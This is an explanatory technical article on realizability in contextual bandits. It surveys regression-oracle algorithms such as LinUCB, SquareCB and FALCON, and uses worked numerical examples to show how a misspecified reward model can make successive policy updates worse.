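# Realizability in contextual bandits and what happens to policy updates when the reward model is misspecified

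## What is a contextual bandit, and what does realizability assume?

A contextual bandit is a repeated decision problem. In each round, a learner sees some information (the context), picks one of several actions, and observes the reward of that action alone. Websites use contextual bandits to choose advertisements and news articles, and mobile health researchers use them to decide when a prompt might help someone exercise or stop smoking. Many algorithms fit a reward model to past data and act on its predictions. Theorems about these algorithms usually assume realizability, which means that the true average reward, as a function of context and action, is one of the functions the learner can fit.

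### The protocol

*A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) treats choosing a story for the Yahoo! front page as a contextual bandit problem. In each round, which is one visit, the algorithm receives features that describe the visitor and the candidate articles, then shows one article. The reward is 1 if the visitor clicks and 0 otherwise. The algorithm doesn't find out whether the visitor would have clicked on a different article, unlike in ordinary supervised learning, where every example comes with its right answer. On a log of more than 33 million events, the paper's algorithm, LinUCB, got 12.5% more clicks than a standard bandit algorithm that ignored the context.

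In general, a contextual bandit problem has T rounds and K actions, also called arms. Each round t has a context x_t and a reward between 0 and 1 for each action. The learner sees x_t but not the rewards, chooses an action a_t, and then observes only that action's reward, r_t(a_t). In the standard setting, each round's context and rewards are drawn together from a fixed, unknown distribution, independently of other rounds.

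A policy is a rule that maps each context to an action, or to a probability for each action. Write f*(x, a) for the true expected reward of action a in context x. The optimal policy π* picks the action with the highest f*(x, a), and the learner's regret is the expected reward it gives up by doing anything else:

Regret(T) = Σ_t [ f*(x_t, π*(x_t)) − f*(x_t, a_t) ]

The growth rate of this sum matters most. If regret is of order √T, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. When T is a million, for example, √T is a thousand, or about one lost click per thousand visits. If regret is proportional to T, the learner keeps losing the same amount per round on average, however long it runs.

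A learner that always shows the article with the best record so far may never learn that another article is better. It therefore has to explore by choosing actions that look worse to learn about them, though each such choice may reduce its immediate reward. The simplest scheme, ε-greedy, picks an action at random in a small fraction ε of rounds and the best-looking action in the rest.

### Reward models and regression oracles

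A table of average rewards is practical only when there are few possible contexts. Visitors to a news site rarely share exactly the same features, so the learner instead fits a reward model f(x, a), which predicts the expected reward of each action in each context. It picks the model from a model class F, such as all linear functions of the features, all regression trees of some depth, or all weight settings of a neural network. Every model f has an induced policy π_f, which chooses the action with the highest predicted reward. A model update refits the model on the data collected so far and derives the next policy from it.

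Theorists often separate fitting the reward model from choosing actions. They treat the fitting procedure as a black box, called a regression oracle, and ask how good the choices can be given a guarantee on the oracle. *Taming the Monster Every Context* (Qin and Zhang, 2026) defines the two kinds of oracle in current use. The first, an offline regression oracle, takes a batch of n independent (context, action, reward) triples from one distribution and returns a model f̂ in F. It guarantees a bound on the average of (f̂(x, a) − f*(x, a))² over that same distribution. For a finite class F, the bound is of order log(|F|/δ)/n, with probability 1 − δ.

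An online regression oracle works round by round. It receives a context and an action, makes a prediction ŷ_t, and then sees the real reward. Foster and Rakhlin (2020), in *Beyond UCB*, require that its total squared error exceed that of the best single model in hindsight by no more than some known amount:

Σ_t (ŷ_t − r_t)² − min over f in F of Σ_t (f(x_t, a_t) − r_t)² ≤ Reg_Sq(T)

This must hold for every sequence of contexts and actions, including sequences that an adversary chooses in response to earlier predictions. For a finite class F, Reg_Sq(T) can be as small as 2 log|F|, and for linear functions of d features it is of order d log(T/d).

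Access to an offline oracle is the milder assumption, because offline oracles have statistical guarantees for many more model classes. But bandit data are not independent across rounds, since early rewards influence later actions. A common solution is to divide time into epochs, blocks of rounds during which the model stays fixed, so that the triples of context, action and reward within a block are independent draws. The theorems for offline oracles also require the contexts to be independent draws from one distribution, while Foster and Rakhlin's result allows contexts in any order.

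### The assumption

Agarwal, Dudík and colleagues (2012), in *Contextual Bandit Learning with Predictable Rewards*, state realizability in the form that most later papers use:

There is a function f* in F such that f*(x, a) = E[r(a) | x] for every context x and every action a.

Realizability requires the class to contain a function that gives the correct expected reward for all K actions in every context, including actions that a sensible learner would soon stop trying.

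Realizability concerns only the mean of the reward. If 4% of visitors with certain features click on a certain article, a model that predicts 0.04 satisfies the assumption, even though it is off by 0.04 or 0.96 on every visit. The noise may be large or skewed, and it may differ from one context to the next.

Whether variation in reward counts as noise depends on how the context is defined. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) shows this with a small example. Suppose there is one action and two equally likely contexts, with reward 1 in one context and 0 in the other, and F contains only a function that always predicts 0.5. Realizability fails. If a preprocessing step merges the two contexts before the learner sees them, the reward becomes a coin flip with mean 0.5 and realizability holds, even though the regression receives the same data and makes the same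 predictions as before.

The link between the mean and least squares takes one line of algebra. For any model f,

E[(f(x, a) − r)²] − E[(f*(x, a) − r)²] = E[(f(x, a) − f*(x, a))²]

because the cross term vanishes when r averages to f*(x, a). Agarwal and colleagues prove that this holds under any distribution of actions, provided that the choice of action does not depend on the reward draw. So if f* is in the class, it minimises the expected squared error whatever policy collected the data, and this is the fact on which the proofs lean. When no model in F equals f* (misspecification), the most one can ask for is the best-in-class model, the member of F closest to f* in mean squared error. That model has to come with a stated distribution of contexts and actions, since a different mix of data will in general have a different closest member.

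### Stronger than containing a good policy

Realizability is a much stronger assumption than the claim that some model in F leads to the right choices. For linear policies, which pick the action with the highest linear score, *Instance-optimal PAC Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* (2022) separates the case where the true rewards have no assumed relation to the features from the case where the rewards are linear in them.

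*Tractable contextual bandits beyond realizability* (Krishnamurthy, Hadad and Athey, 2021) gives an example with two actions. The context x is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Action 1 has mean reward 0 when x is at most 0.5 and mean reward 1 when x is above 0.5. Action 2 has mean reward 0.5 for every x. The optimal policy chooses action 1 when x is above 0.5 and action 2 otherwise.

Let F be the class of models that are linear in x for each action. No straight line equals a step, so realizability fails. With x uniform on [0, 1], the least-squares line for action 1 is 1.5x − 0.25. It predicts −0.25 at x = 0 and 1.25 at x = 1, values that the mean reward never takes, and its error approaches 1/2 next to the step. But the line crosses 0.5 exactly at x = 0.5, so the fitted model induces the optimal policy despite a mean squared error of 1/16 on action 1. Choosing well requires only that the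 predictions rank the actions correctly in each context, a weaker condition than realizability, which requires some model in F to match the mean rewards exactly.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that realizability "can, but does not necessarily, improve our ability to learn." They show this with two model classes that produce the same set of N policies. In the first, the model for the best policy is the true f*, and every other model misses the true mean by a squared error of at least 1/20 on every context and action. Their algorithm, Regressor Elimination, discards models that predict badly. Here it discards all the wrong ones after a number of rounds proportional to log(N/δ) and has no regret from then on. In the second class, every model predicts 1/2 except on one action per context, where it predicts slightly more. Trying one action therefore gives almost no information about the others,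 and every algorithm has regret of order √(KT log N / log K) on some instance, even though realizability holds.

### Why algorithms assume it

A shared reward model is useful in practice because it lets data on some actions and contexts inform predictions about others. Li and colleagues note that a teenage boy is more likely to want an article about iPods than one about retirement plans. A model built on user and article features can learn this pattern from a modest number of clicks and apply it to a new visitor. Under a linear model with d features, the learner estimates only d coefficients, so regret grows with d and depends weakly or not at all on the number of actions. These benefits rely on the model class containing the true reward function. If it does not, errors in the fit for some actions and contexts carry over to others.

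Realizability also replaces a hard computation with a routine one. An agnostic algorithm, which assumes nothing about rewards and competes with the best policy in a given set, typically has to solve a classification problem that is intractable in general. Foster, Agarwal and colleagues (2018) argued in *Practical Contextual Bandits with Regression Oracles* that least squares is a far more reasonable requirement, since standard software already solves it for many function classes. Foster and Rakhlin then proved that, under realizability, any online regression oracle yields a bandit algorithm with regret at most a constant times √(KT · Reg_Sq(T)), up to a smaller term, where Reg_Sq(T) is the oracle's own square-loss regret.

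Simchi-Levi and Xu (2020) point out a further benefit of realizability in *Bypassing the Monster*. When f* is in F, the policy induced by f* is the best of all policies, so small regret necessarily means high reward. Small regret against an arbitrary set of policies doesn't guarantee this, because the best policy in the set may itself be poor.

The realizability assumption is about as old as the contextual bandit problem. Foster and Rakhlin credit essentially the first formulation of the problem to a 1999 paper by Abe and Long, which already assumed linear rewards. Linear and generalised linear models, including LinUCB, dominated the next decade. As far as Simchi-Levi and Xu know, Agarwal and colleagues were the first to study an arbitrary finite class under realizability alone. Their algorithm, Regressor Elimination, achieved regret of order √(KT log|F|) up to logarithmic factors, but it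 had to go through the whole class in every round, which is impractical for a large F. Foster, Agarwal and colleagues called a regression oracle instead, though their method could have regret proportional to T in bad cases. In 2020 Foster and Rakhlin reached the optimal rate with an online oracle, and Simchi-Levi and Xu reached it with an offline oracle and only about log T refits. Qin and Zhang later extended the offline approach to very large sets of actions. They still assume realizability by default and treat misspecification as a variant.

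### Why it fails in practice

Few people who use these methods believe that realizability holds exactly. *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits* (Foster, Gentile and colleagues, 2021) states that exact realizability does not typically hold in practice. *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits* (Guo and Xu, 2026) describes misspecification as common, especially where data are scarce and outcomes noisy. It notes that the process generating rewards is rarely known, and that misspecification also has several more specific causes.

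Realizability can fail when features are missing. In a recommender system, an item's features do not capture everything about it, such as its intrinsic popularity. Zhu and Kveton (2022), in *Robust Contextual Linear Bandits*, write the mean reward of item i as a linear function of the features plus an item-specific constant v_i. A model with one shared set of coefficients and no such constant cannot represent this, and it may rank the wrong item first. Giving every item its own full set of coefficients avoids the problem, but then the items no longer share data.

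Features of the person can be missing too. *Co-Exploration and Co-Exploitation via Shared Structure in Multi-Task Bandits* (2025) includes a test in which rewards are linear in a user's full context but the learner sees only one component of it, and the paper describes a purely linear policy on that component as insufficient. Whether a hidden feature breaks realizability in the strict sense depends on how it varies with the visible ones, because f*(x, a) is defined as the mean reward given what the learner sees. A hidden feature that is independent of the visible one adds only a constant to each action's mean reward, so a linear class with an intercept still contains f*. The learner loses information, but its model is correct. If the hidden feature tends to rise and then fall as the visible one increases, the mean reward curves as well, and the linear class no longer contains f*.

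Noisy contexts can also break realizability. *Online learning in bandits with predicted context* (Guo, Xu and Murphy, 2023) gives the example of Sense2Stop, a mobile health study with people trying to quit smoking. The relevant context is whether the person is physiologically stressed at that moment, but the algorithm receives only a likelihood of stress that another model computes from sensor data. Suppose the reward is linear in the true context x, with coefficients θ_a for action a, and the learner sees x̃ = x + ε. The expected reward given x̃ is then generally not θ_a·x̃, because an unusually high reading probably contains a positive error. If x and ε are both normally distributed, the expected reward is still linear in x̃, with a flatter slope, so a linear class can represent it. But if x takes just two values, stressed or not, the expected reward is an S-shaped function of x̃, which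 no linear class can represent.

Finally, Guo and Xu observe that practitioners often deliberately adopt a simpler working model to stabilise learning and to trade bias against variance. Krishnamurthy and colleagues add that theory built on realizability cannot capture this trade-off, since it assumes that some model in the class has no bias. Enlarging F until it surely contains f* also raises the optimal regret under realizability, √(KT log|F|), which grows with the size of the class. In a trial with a few hundred noisy observations, a linear model that is slightly wrong may well earn more reward than a neural network that could be exactly right.

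## How does a fitted reward model become the next policy?

The simplest way to act on a reward model is to follow its induced policy, but a learner that does so never explores on purpose. The main algorithms therefore add exploration. LinUCB and OFUL add a bonus to actions whose rewards are uncertain, Thompson sampling acts on a randomly drawn model, and SquareCB and FALCON convert the predictions into probabilities of choosing each action.

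### Confidence bonuses: LinUCB and OFUL

LinUCB and OFUL both assume that the expected reward is linear, so that f*(x, a) = θ*·φ(x, a), where φ(x, a) is a vector of d features and θ* holds the unknown coefficients. From the features φ_s and rewards r_s of all earlier rounds, the learner computes

A = λI + Σ_s φ_s φ_sᵀ and θ̂ = A⁻¹ Σ_s r_s φ_s

This is ridge regression, which is least squares with a small penalty λ on large coefficients. LinUCB then takes the action with the highest value of

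θ̂·φ(x, a) + α √( φ(x, a)ᵀ A⁻¹ φ(x, a) )

The first term is the predicted reward. The second is the bonus, which is large when the learner has seen few examples with features like φ(x, a). The constant α sets the weight on the bonus.

Suppose the only feature of an article is its identity. The bonus is then α/√(λ + n), where n is the number of times the learner has shown the article. Take λ = 1 and α = 0.2. Article A has a predicted click rate of 0.05 after 9,999 showings, so its bonus is 0.002. Article B has a predicted rate of 0.04 after 99 showings, so its bonus is 0.02. LinUCB compares 0.052 with 0.060 and shows B. If B's predicted rate is still 0.04 after 399 showings, its bonus is 0.01 and its total is 0.050, so LinUCB goes back to A.

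Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári introduced OFUL in *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits* (2011). It has the same form as LinUCB, but its multiplier, of order √(d log T), comes from a theorem. They prove that if rewards are linear in the features and the noise has light tails, then with high probability θ* lies inside a known ellipsoid around θ̂ in every round. OFUL chooses the action with the highest predicted reward under any coefficients in that ellipsoid. This prediction is therefore at least the true reward of the best action, and the regret in a round is at most twice the chosen action's bonus. Over T rounds, the bonuses sum to d√T, up to logarithmic factors.

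The guarantee that θ* lies inside the ellipsoid relies on realizability. The bonus depends on the features of past choices, not their rewards, so it shrinks just as fast when the rewards are not linear and no θ* exists.

### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling replaces the bonus with randomness. In the linear case, the learner draws a coefficient vector from a normal distribution with mean θ̂ and covariance v²A⁻¹, then takes the action with the highest predicted reward under that vector. In the example with two articles and v = 0.2, the drawn click rates have means 0.05 and 0.04 and standard deviations 0.002 and 0.02. The learner shows B whenever B's draw is higher, which happens in about 31% of such rounds.

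*Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits with Linear Payoffs* (Agrawal and Goyal, 2013) proves a regret bound of order d^{3/2}√T up to logarithmic factors, which is larger than OFUL's bound by a factor of √d. Feel-Good Thompson Sampling (Zhang, 2022), a variant that gives extra weight to models that predict high rewards, removes this extra factor.

These methods are hard to extend beyond linear and similar models. Simchi-Levi and Xu explain that a confidence bonus needs an error bound that shrinks in each individual context, but for a general class, regression guarantees a small error only on average over contexts. Thompson sampling is also hard to compute for general classes. Foster and Rakhlin note that people instead use heuristics such as refitting on resampled data, which have strong guarantees only in special cases.

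### Inverse gap weighting

Inverse gap weighting needs only the predictions themselves. Let f be the fitted model and let "best" stand for the action with the highest prediction in context x. Every other action a gets probability

p(a | x) = 1 / ( K + γ ( f(x, best) − f(x, a) ) )

and the predicted best action gets the remaining probability, which is always at least 1/K. The parameter γ controls how far the learner trusts the model.

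Take K = 3, γ = 100 and predictions of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5. The second action has a gap of 0.1 and gets probability 1/(3 + 10), or about 0.077. The third has a gap of 0.3 and gets 1/(3 + 30), or about 0.030. The first gets the remaining 0.893. Other values of γ give the following probabilities:

| γ | Predicted 0.8 | Predicted 0.7 | Predicted 0.5 | Predicted reward given up per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
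| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.133 |
| 10 | 0.583 | 0.250 | 0.167 | 0.075 |
| 100 | 0.893 | 0.077 | 0.030 | 0.017 |
| 1,000 | 0.987 | 0.010 | 0.003 | 0.002 |

The last column cannot exceed (K − 1)/γ, because each action other than the best contributes gap/(K + γ · gap), which is less than 1/γ. This bound is inverse gap weighting's advantage over ε-greedy, which explores a terrible action as often as a nearly optimal one. According to Foster and Rakhlin, ε-greedy with an online oracle has regret of order T^{2/3}, compared with √T for inverse gap weighting.

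The rule comes from Abe and Long's 1999 paper, and Foster and Rakhlin write that later work on linear bandits had largely forgotten it.

### SquareCB

Foster and Rakhlin's SquareCB algorithm combines inverse gap weighting with an online regression oracle. In each round, it gets a prediction ŷ(a) for every action from the oracle, computes the action probabilities, samples an action, and passes the context, action and observed reward to the oracle. The model changes after every round, while γ stays fixed.

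The proof works one round at a time. Whatever the predictions are,

expected regret in the round ≤ 2K/γ + (γ/4) Σ_a p(a) ( ŷ(a) − f*(x, a) )²

To see why the weighting rule gives this, suppose the predictions put the truly best action a* at a distance Δ below the top prediction, and underrate it by e. The true reward of a* then exceeds the top prediction by e − Δ. For any positive numbers, e is at most (γ/4)p(a*)e² + 1/(γp(a*)). Under inverse gap weighting 1/p(a*) is at most K + γΔ, so the last term is at most K/γ + Δ. The two Δs cancel and leave

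e − Δ ≤ (γ/4) p(a*) e² + K/γ

Underestimating an action's reward can cause large regret only if it also produces a large squared error on actions the learner actually takes, and the oracle will correct that error. A similar argument covers actions whose rewards the model overestimates. Deliberate exploration adds at most (K − 1)/γ to the expected regret in each round.

Summed over T rounds, the bound is 2KT/γ plus γ/4 times the total squared error. A larger γ reduces the first term and increases the second. Foster and Rakhlin balance them with γ = √(KT / (Reg_Sq(T) + log(2/δ))) and prove that regret is at most 4√(KT · Reg_Sq(T)) + 8√(KT log(2/δ)) with probability at least 1 − δ.

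### FALCON

FALCON, from Simchi-Levi and Xu, applies the same weighting rule to a model that an offline oracle fits. In the standard schedule, epoch m ends at round 2^m, so each epoch is as long as all the earlier ones together. At the start of an epoch, FALCON

1. fits f̂_m by ordinary least squares to all the data so far;
2. raises γ to γ_m = c √( Kτ / log(|F| · m · log τ / δ) ), where τ is the number of rounds already played and c is a constant (in the first epoch γ is 1);
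3. uses inverse gap weighting with f̂_m and γ_m in every round until the epoch ends.

A million rounds take 20 epochs and 19 refits. If the learner knows T in advance, epoch m can instead end at round 2T^{1 − 2^{−m}}. When T is a million, the learner then refits only four times, after rounds 2,000, 63,245, 355,655 and 843,393. This schedule increases regret by at most a factor of order log log T. Infrequent refits are useful when outcomes arrive late and in batches, as they can in a clinical trial or a recommender system.

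A more general version, FALCON+, accepts any offline regression method with a known error bound. It fits each model only to the previous epoch's rounds to keep the data independent, and it sets γ_m to ½√(K / error bound). A smaller bound on the model's squared error therefore gives a larger γ_m, which makes the algorithm follow the model's predictions more closely.

The constants in the theorem are very conservative. FALCON's proof uses c = 1/30. With three actions, 1,000 models and δ = 0.05, γ is only about 10.6 in the twentieth epoch, after more than half a million rounds. It first exceeds 100, the value in the worked example, after 67 million rounds. Simchi-Levi and Xu list c as a tuning parameter, and anyone who uses FALCON for a realistic number of rounds would want a larger c than the theorem covers.

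### Regret rates under realizability

For a finite class F, Simchi-Levi and Xu prove that FALCON's regret is at most of order √(KT log(|F| log T / δ)) with probability at least 1 − δ. This bound is smaller by a factor of √(log T) than the one for Agarwal and colleagues' Regressor Elimination, and it matches their lower bound up to very small factors. SquareCB has regret of order √(KT log|F|) with a suitable oracle.

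For linear rewards with d features, the algorithms compare as follows, with constants omitted:

| Algorithm | Contexts allowed | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| SupLinUCB, a variant of LinUCB | Fixed in advance | √(dT log³(KT)) |
| OFUL | Any order | d√T, up to logarithms |
| Thompson sampling | Any order | d^{3/2}√T, up to logarithms |
| SquareCB | Any order | √(dKT log(T/d)) |
| FALCON+ | Independent draws | √(KT(d + log T)) |

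The first line is a theorem of Chu, Li and colleagues (2011), who analysed SupLinUCB because LinUCB's choices make its data dependent in ways that complicate the proof. Li, Wang and Zhou (2019) improved the bound to about √(dT log T log K), which is nearly the best possible when an adversary fixes the contexts in advance. FALCON+ does better when contexts are drawn independently and there are few actions, but its regret grows with √K rather than √(log K). Inverse gap weighting explores each action separately and does not use the fact that, in a linear model, data on one action also help predict the rewards of the others.

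Regret grows faster with the number of rounds when the class of reward models is richer. One measure of richness is the number of functions needed to approximate every function in the class to within ε. Foster and Rakhlin show that if the logarithm of this number grows as ε^{−p}, the best achievable regret over T rounds is of order T^{(1+p)/(2+p)}, up to logarithmic factors. For neural networks with suitably bounded weights, p is 2, which gives T^{3/4}. At a million rounds, T^{3/4} is about 32,000, while √T is 1,000.

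Even when one action is clearly best in every context, regret can still be of order √T. For every T, there is a class of at most √(2T) models on two actions such that any algorithm has regret of at least √T/16 on some instance in the class. This holds even though rewards have no noise and the better action's reward is always more than 1/4 higher. But in linear classes, a gap like this reduces regret to order log T.

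Qin and Zhang address the dependence on K. For each context, their algorithm OE2D chooses the action distribution p that minimises the predicted reward lost under p plus 1/γ times a measure of how poorly data from p would support estimates of the other actions' rewards. With K separate actions and no further structure, the solution is p(a) = 1/(ν + γ · gap), with ν chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. For the worked example, this gives probabilities of 0.878, 0.090 and 0.032, almost the same as inverse gap weighting. When rewards in each context are linear in d features, the same method gives regret of order √(dT log|F|) up to logarithmic factors, with no dependence on the number of actions and still only about log T refits.

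### Where the proofs use realizability

Each update to the reward model changes the policy, which determines the data for the next update. An action that had probability 0.25 in one epoch may have 0.03 a few epochs later, so the weight on errors for that action changes from one refit to the next. If F contains f*, this doesn't matter, because f* is the best fit whatever the weights, and the learner can pool data from every past policy.

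SquareCB uses realizability only to bound the squared distance between the oracle's predictions and f*. The single-round inequality involves this distance, but it holds for any true rewards, and Foster and Rakhlin remark that an adversary could even choose them anew each round. The oracle is only guaranteed to predict observed rewards nearly as well as the best model in F. When f* is in F, the oracle must therefore predict them nearly as well as f* does. Because the noise averages out, the total squared distance to f* is then at most about Reg_Sq(T).

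FALCON's proof has to do more, because the data come from old policies and the model is about to define a new one. It begins with a regression bound. With high probability, the squared error of f̂_m, averaged over the data that the old policies collected, satisfies

average of ( f̂_m(x, a) − f*(x, a) )² ≤ K / (4γ_m²)

Simchi-Levi and Xu chose the schedule for γ to make this true. This step uses realizability, because it relies on least squares converging to f* when the class contains f*.

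The next step carries the bound over to other policies. Let R(π) be the true average reward of a policy π and let R̂(π) be the model's estimate of it. If a single old policy p collected the data, then

|R̂(π) − R(π)| ≤ √( E_x[ 1 / p(π(x) | x) ] ) × √( E[ ( f̂(x, a) − f*(x, a) )² ] )

where the second expectation is over the old policy's own choices. The first factor is the price of moving to a new policy, and it depends on how rarely p took the actions that π would take. Suppose the root-mean-square error on the old data is 0.02. If p took π's action with probability 0.893 in every context, the model's estimate of R(π) is off by at most 0.021. If p took it with probability 0.030, the estimate could be off by 0.115. With several past policies, FALCON's proof uses the worst of their prices.

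This inequality follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and is true whether or not f* is in F. It implies that a model with small error on old data gives usable estimates for new policies. Realizability is needed only to make that error small.

Inverse gap weighting keeps the price under control. The formula implies that the average of 1/p(π(x) | x) is at most K plus γ times the predicted regret of π. The algorithm therefore takes a policy's actions rarely only if its current model predicts that the policy is bad. That would be no comfort if the model were wrong about a good policy, so Simchi-Levi and Xu prove by induction over epochs that this cannot go too far. For every policy π and every epoch m,

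true regret of π ≤ 2 × predicted regret of π + 5.15K/γ_m

and the same holds with "true" and "predicted" exchanged. Consider the optimal policy, whose true regret is zero. By the induction hypothesis, its predicted regret in any earlier epoch was at most 5.15K/γ, for that epoch's γ. Its price was therefore at most K + 5.15K = 6.15K, and the new model's estimate of its value is off by at most about 1.24K/γ_m. The algorithm has kept taking the optimal policy's actions often enough to go on estimating its value well. Estimates for bad policies may be much less accurate, but the factor of 2 leaves room for that.

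FALCON gives up at most K/γ_m in predicted reward per round, so its true expected regret per round is at most 2K/γ_m + 5.15K/γ_m = 7.15K/γ_m. Because γ_m grows like the square root of the number of rounds played, the bound summed over all rounds is of order √(KT log|F|). With the cautious constants, the bound takes a long time to become informative. In the example with three actions and 1,000 models, it is still about 2 per round in the twentieth epoch, although no policy can lose more than 1 per round.

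The argument covers every policy at once, including those that no model in F induces. An agnostic algorithm must estimate the value of each policy in its set directly from data, so its regret grows with the logarithm of the number of policies. FALCON needs one accurate model, and its regret depends on the size of F instead. Simchi-Levi and Xu regard this as the main value of realizability, which improves the predictions and also removes the need to search over a restricted set of policies.

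Qin and Zhang point to a different step in their own analysis, Lemma 4, which they describe as the only place where realizability enters. The lemma corresponds to the inequality for |R̂(π) − R(π)|, but it holds for each context separately and replaces 1/p with a quantity they call coverage. Coverage measures how much two models in F can differ in the average reward they predict for the new actions, relative to how much they differ on the actions the old policy took. The lemma applies to f̂ and f* only if both are in F.

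Suppose there are many actions, each with a single feature between 0 and 1, rewards are linear in that feature, and the old policy took only the actions at 0 and 0.5. The fitted line's error at 1 is twice its error at 0.5 minus its error at 0, so small errors on the old data guarantee a small error at 1, even though the old policy never took that action and FALCON's measure would be infinite for it. But if the true reward bends somewhere between 0.5 and 1, f̂ − f* is no longer linear, and the old data don't bound the error at 1.

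The regret bound in Qin and Zhang's paper also depends on realizability outside Lemma 4. According to the same appendix, without realizability, least squares loses its guarantee that the squared error shrinks towards zero as data accumulate, and the regret bound relies on that guarantee. With a modest number of separate actions, the measure based on 1/p is valid for any pair of functions, inside F or not, so realizability is needed only for the regression bound. With very many actions, the algorithm also relies on F to predict rewards for actions it has hardly tried.

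## Why can updating the model make the policy worse?

A misspecified model can't be accurate everywhere, so a least-squares fit is most accurate where it has the most data. Each model update changes the policy, and the new policy changes which combinations of context and action appear in the data, which changes the next fit. A good policy can therefore generate data that lead to a bad model, even when the data are unlimited and noiseless.

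### A good policy can produce a bad model

In the step-function example from Krishnamurthy and colleagues, action 1's mean reward jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0.5, and action 2's is always 0.5. The learner fits a straight line to each action's rewards. The optimal policy earns 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75 per round. Always taking the same action earns 0.5, whichever action it is.

When actions are chosen at random, the fitted line for action 1 is 1.5x − 0.25. Its slope is the covariance between x and the reward, 1/8, divided by the variance of x, 1/12. This fit induces the optimal policy.

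Suppose the learner follows this optimal policy and refits the model to the resulting data. The policy takes action 1 only when x is above 0.5, where the mean reward is always 1, so the best line for action 1 is flat at 1. Action 2's line stays at 0.5. The new model ranks action 1 higher in every context, so the new policy always takes it, and the expected reward falls from 0.75 to 0.5. Krishnamurthy and colleagues offer this as an extreme thought experiment. The bad model perfectly fits the data it was fitted to, so the learner could not discover the problem by checking the residuals.

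A little exploration doesn't fix this. Suppose the learner always takes action 1 when x is above 0.5 and takes it in 10% of rounds when x is below 0.5. About 9.1% of action 1's data then come from below 0.5. Across all of action 1's data, the mean of x is 0.705, the mean reward is 0.909, the covariance of x and reward is 0.0413, and the variance of x is 0.0415. The fitted line is 0.909 + 0.996(x − 0.705), which predicts a reward of 0.5 at x = 0.294. The next induced policy therefore wrongly takes action 1 between 0.294 and 0.5, and it earns 0.647 per round on average.

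In general, if the learner takes action 1 in a share r of the rounds below 0.5, the line crosses 0.5 at

x = 0.5 − (1 − r²) / (48r)

The table follows one update for several values of r. It assumes unlimited data and a correct line for action 2.

| Share of rounds below 0.5 with action 1 | Reward of the policy that collects the data | Fitted line for action 1 | Mean squared error on action 1's data | Crosses 0.5 at | Reward of the next induced policy |
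|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.500 | 1.50x − 0.25 | 0.063 | 0.50 | 0.750 |
| 50% | 0.625 | 1.45x − 0.18 | 0.061 | 0.47 | 0.734 |
| 10% | 0.725 | 1.00x + 0.21 | 0.041 | 0.29 | 0.647 |
| 5% | 0.738 | 0.70x + 0.44 | 0.029 | 0.08 | 0.542 |
| 4% | 0.740 | 0.61x + 0.51 | 0.026 | never | 0.500 |
| 0% | 0.750 | 1 | 0 | never | 0.500 |

As the policy that collects the data improves, the policy learned from that data gets worse. The model's error on its own data also falls from row to row, so judging the updates by goodness of fit would make them look like improvements. Once r drops below about 4.2%, the fitted line lies above 0.5 for every x, and the learner stops choosing action 2.

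### Why the best fit moves

For a linear class, the fitted model f for action a satisfies one equation for each feature. In expectation, that equation is

E_x [ p(a | x) · φ(x) · ( f*(x, a) − f(x, a) ) ] = 0

where φ(x) is the feature and p(a | x) is the probability with which the old policy took action a. If f* is in the class, then f = f* makes the last factor zero in every context, and the probabilities don't matter. If f* is outside the class, the errors f* − f can only cancel out across contexts, with positive errors in some and negative errors in others. Changing the weights p(a | x) upsets this balance, and a different f restores it. Guo and Xu make the same point about a broad family of estimators, and they note that dividing each term by p(a | x) would remove the dependence on the policy.

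More data does not help, because it only brings the fit closer to the best model for the current weights. In the example, the policy induced by the previous fit determines those weights.

The outcome, though, depends on whether the learner refits to all its data or only to the latest. If a learner takes action 1 exactly when x is above a threshold c and refits only to data from that policy, the new line usually crosses 0.5 at a different threshold. The two thresholds agree only at c = 2 − √2.5, or about 0.419. Refitting leaves that policy unchanged, and the policy earns 0.709 per round, 0.041 less than the optimal policy.

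If the learner uses only the latest data, it moves away from this threshold. Starting from c = 0.43, successive refits move the threshold to 0.38 and then 0.48. The next refit gives a line above 0.5 everywhere, so the learner always takes action 1. It then observes action 1's reward across the whole range of x, and the next fit is 1.5x − 0.25 again. From then on, the learner alternates between the optimal policy and always taking action 1, provided it explores just enough to keep action 2's line at 0.5.

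If the learner pools all its past data, each new batch changes the mix only slightly, so the threshold stops swinging and settles at 0.419. The learner then loses 0.041 per round indefinitely, and its regret grows linearly with T, even though the model class contains a model that induces the optimal policy.

### LinUCB moves away from a good policy

Krishnamurthy and colleagues simulated LinUCB on this example, with reward noise of variance 0.01 and a model update after every 100 observations. They averaged the regret over 100 runs and plotted the fitted lines from one run. After a few hundred observations, the lines were close to the best fit under random action choice, and regret was small. As LinUCB kept following the nearly optimal policy with negligible exploration, the line for action 1 moved away from that fit, and regret per round rose again.

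The calculation for pooled data predicts this behaviour, since LinUCB fits to its entire history. The calculation ignores LinUCB's confidence bonuses, but these need not prevent the drift because they measure only one kind of uncertainty.

### Confidence intervals tighten around the wrong value

LinUCB's bonus reflects how much the noise in past rewards could have shifted the fitted line. It leaves out the gap between the best line and the true reward, a bias that does not shrink as data accumulate.

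Suppose the learner has 10,000 observations of action 1, all from the optimal policy and therefore all above x = 0.5. With a bonus multiplier of 1 and a negligible penalty on the coefficients, the bonus is 0.010 at x = 0.75, in the middle of the data, and 0.053 at x = 0. The bonus is about five times larger at x = 0 because the formula accounts for distance from the data. However, the interval there runs from 0.947 to 1.053, and the true mean reward is 0. Four times as much data would halve the interval's width but leave its centre at 1.

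A misspecification that is tiny when measured under random choice can have the same effect. In an appendix, Krishnamurthy and colleagues construct a family of problems with a parameter θ of at most 0.05. Action 1 has mean reward 0.1 for x up to 1 − θ and 1 above that. Action 2's mean reward starts at 1 and falls linearly. They choose its slope so that the line meets the best linear fit for action 1 under random choice at x = 1 − θ. Using that fit therefore gives the optimal policy, which takes action 2 up to 1 − θ and action 1 beyond.

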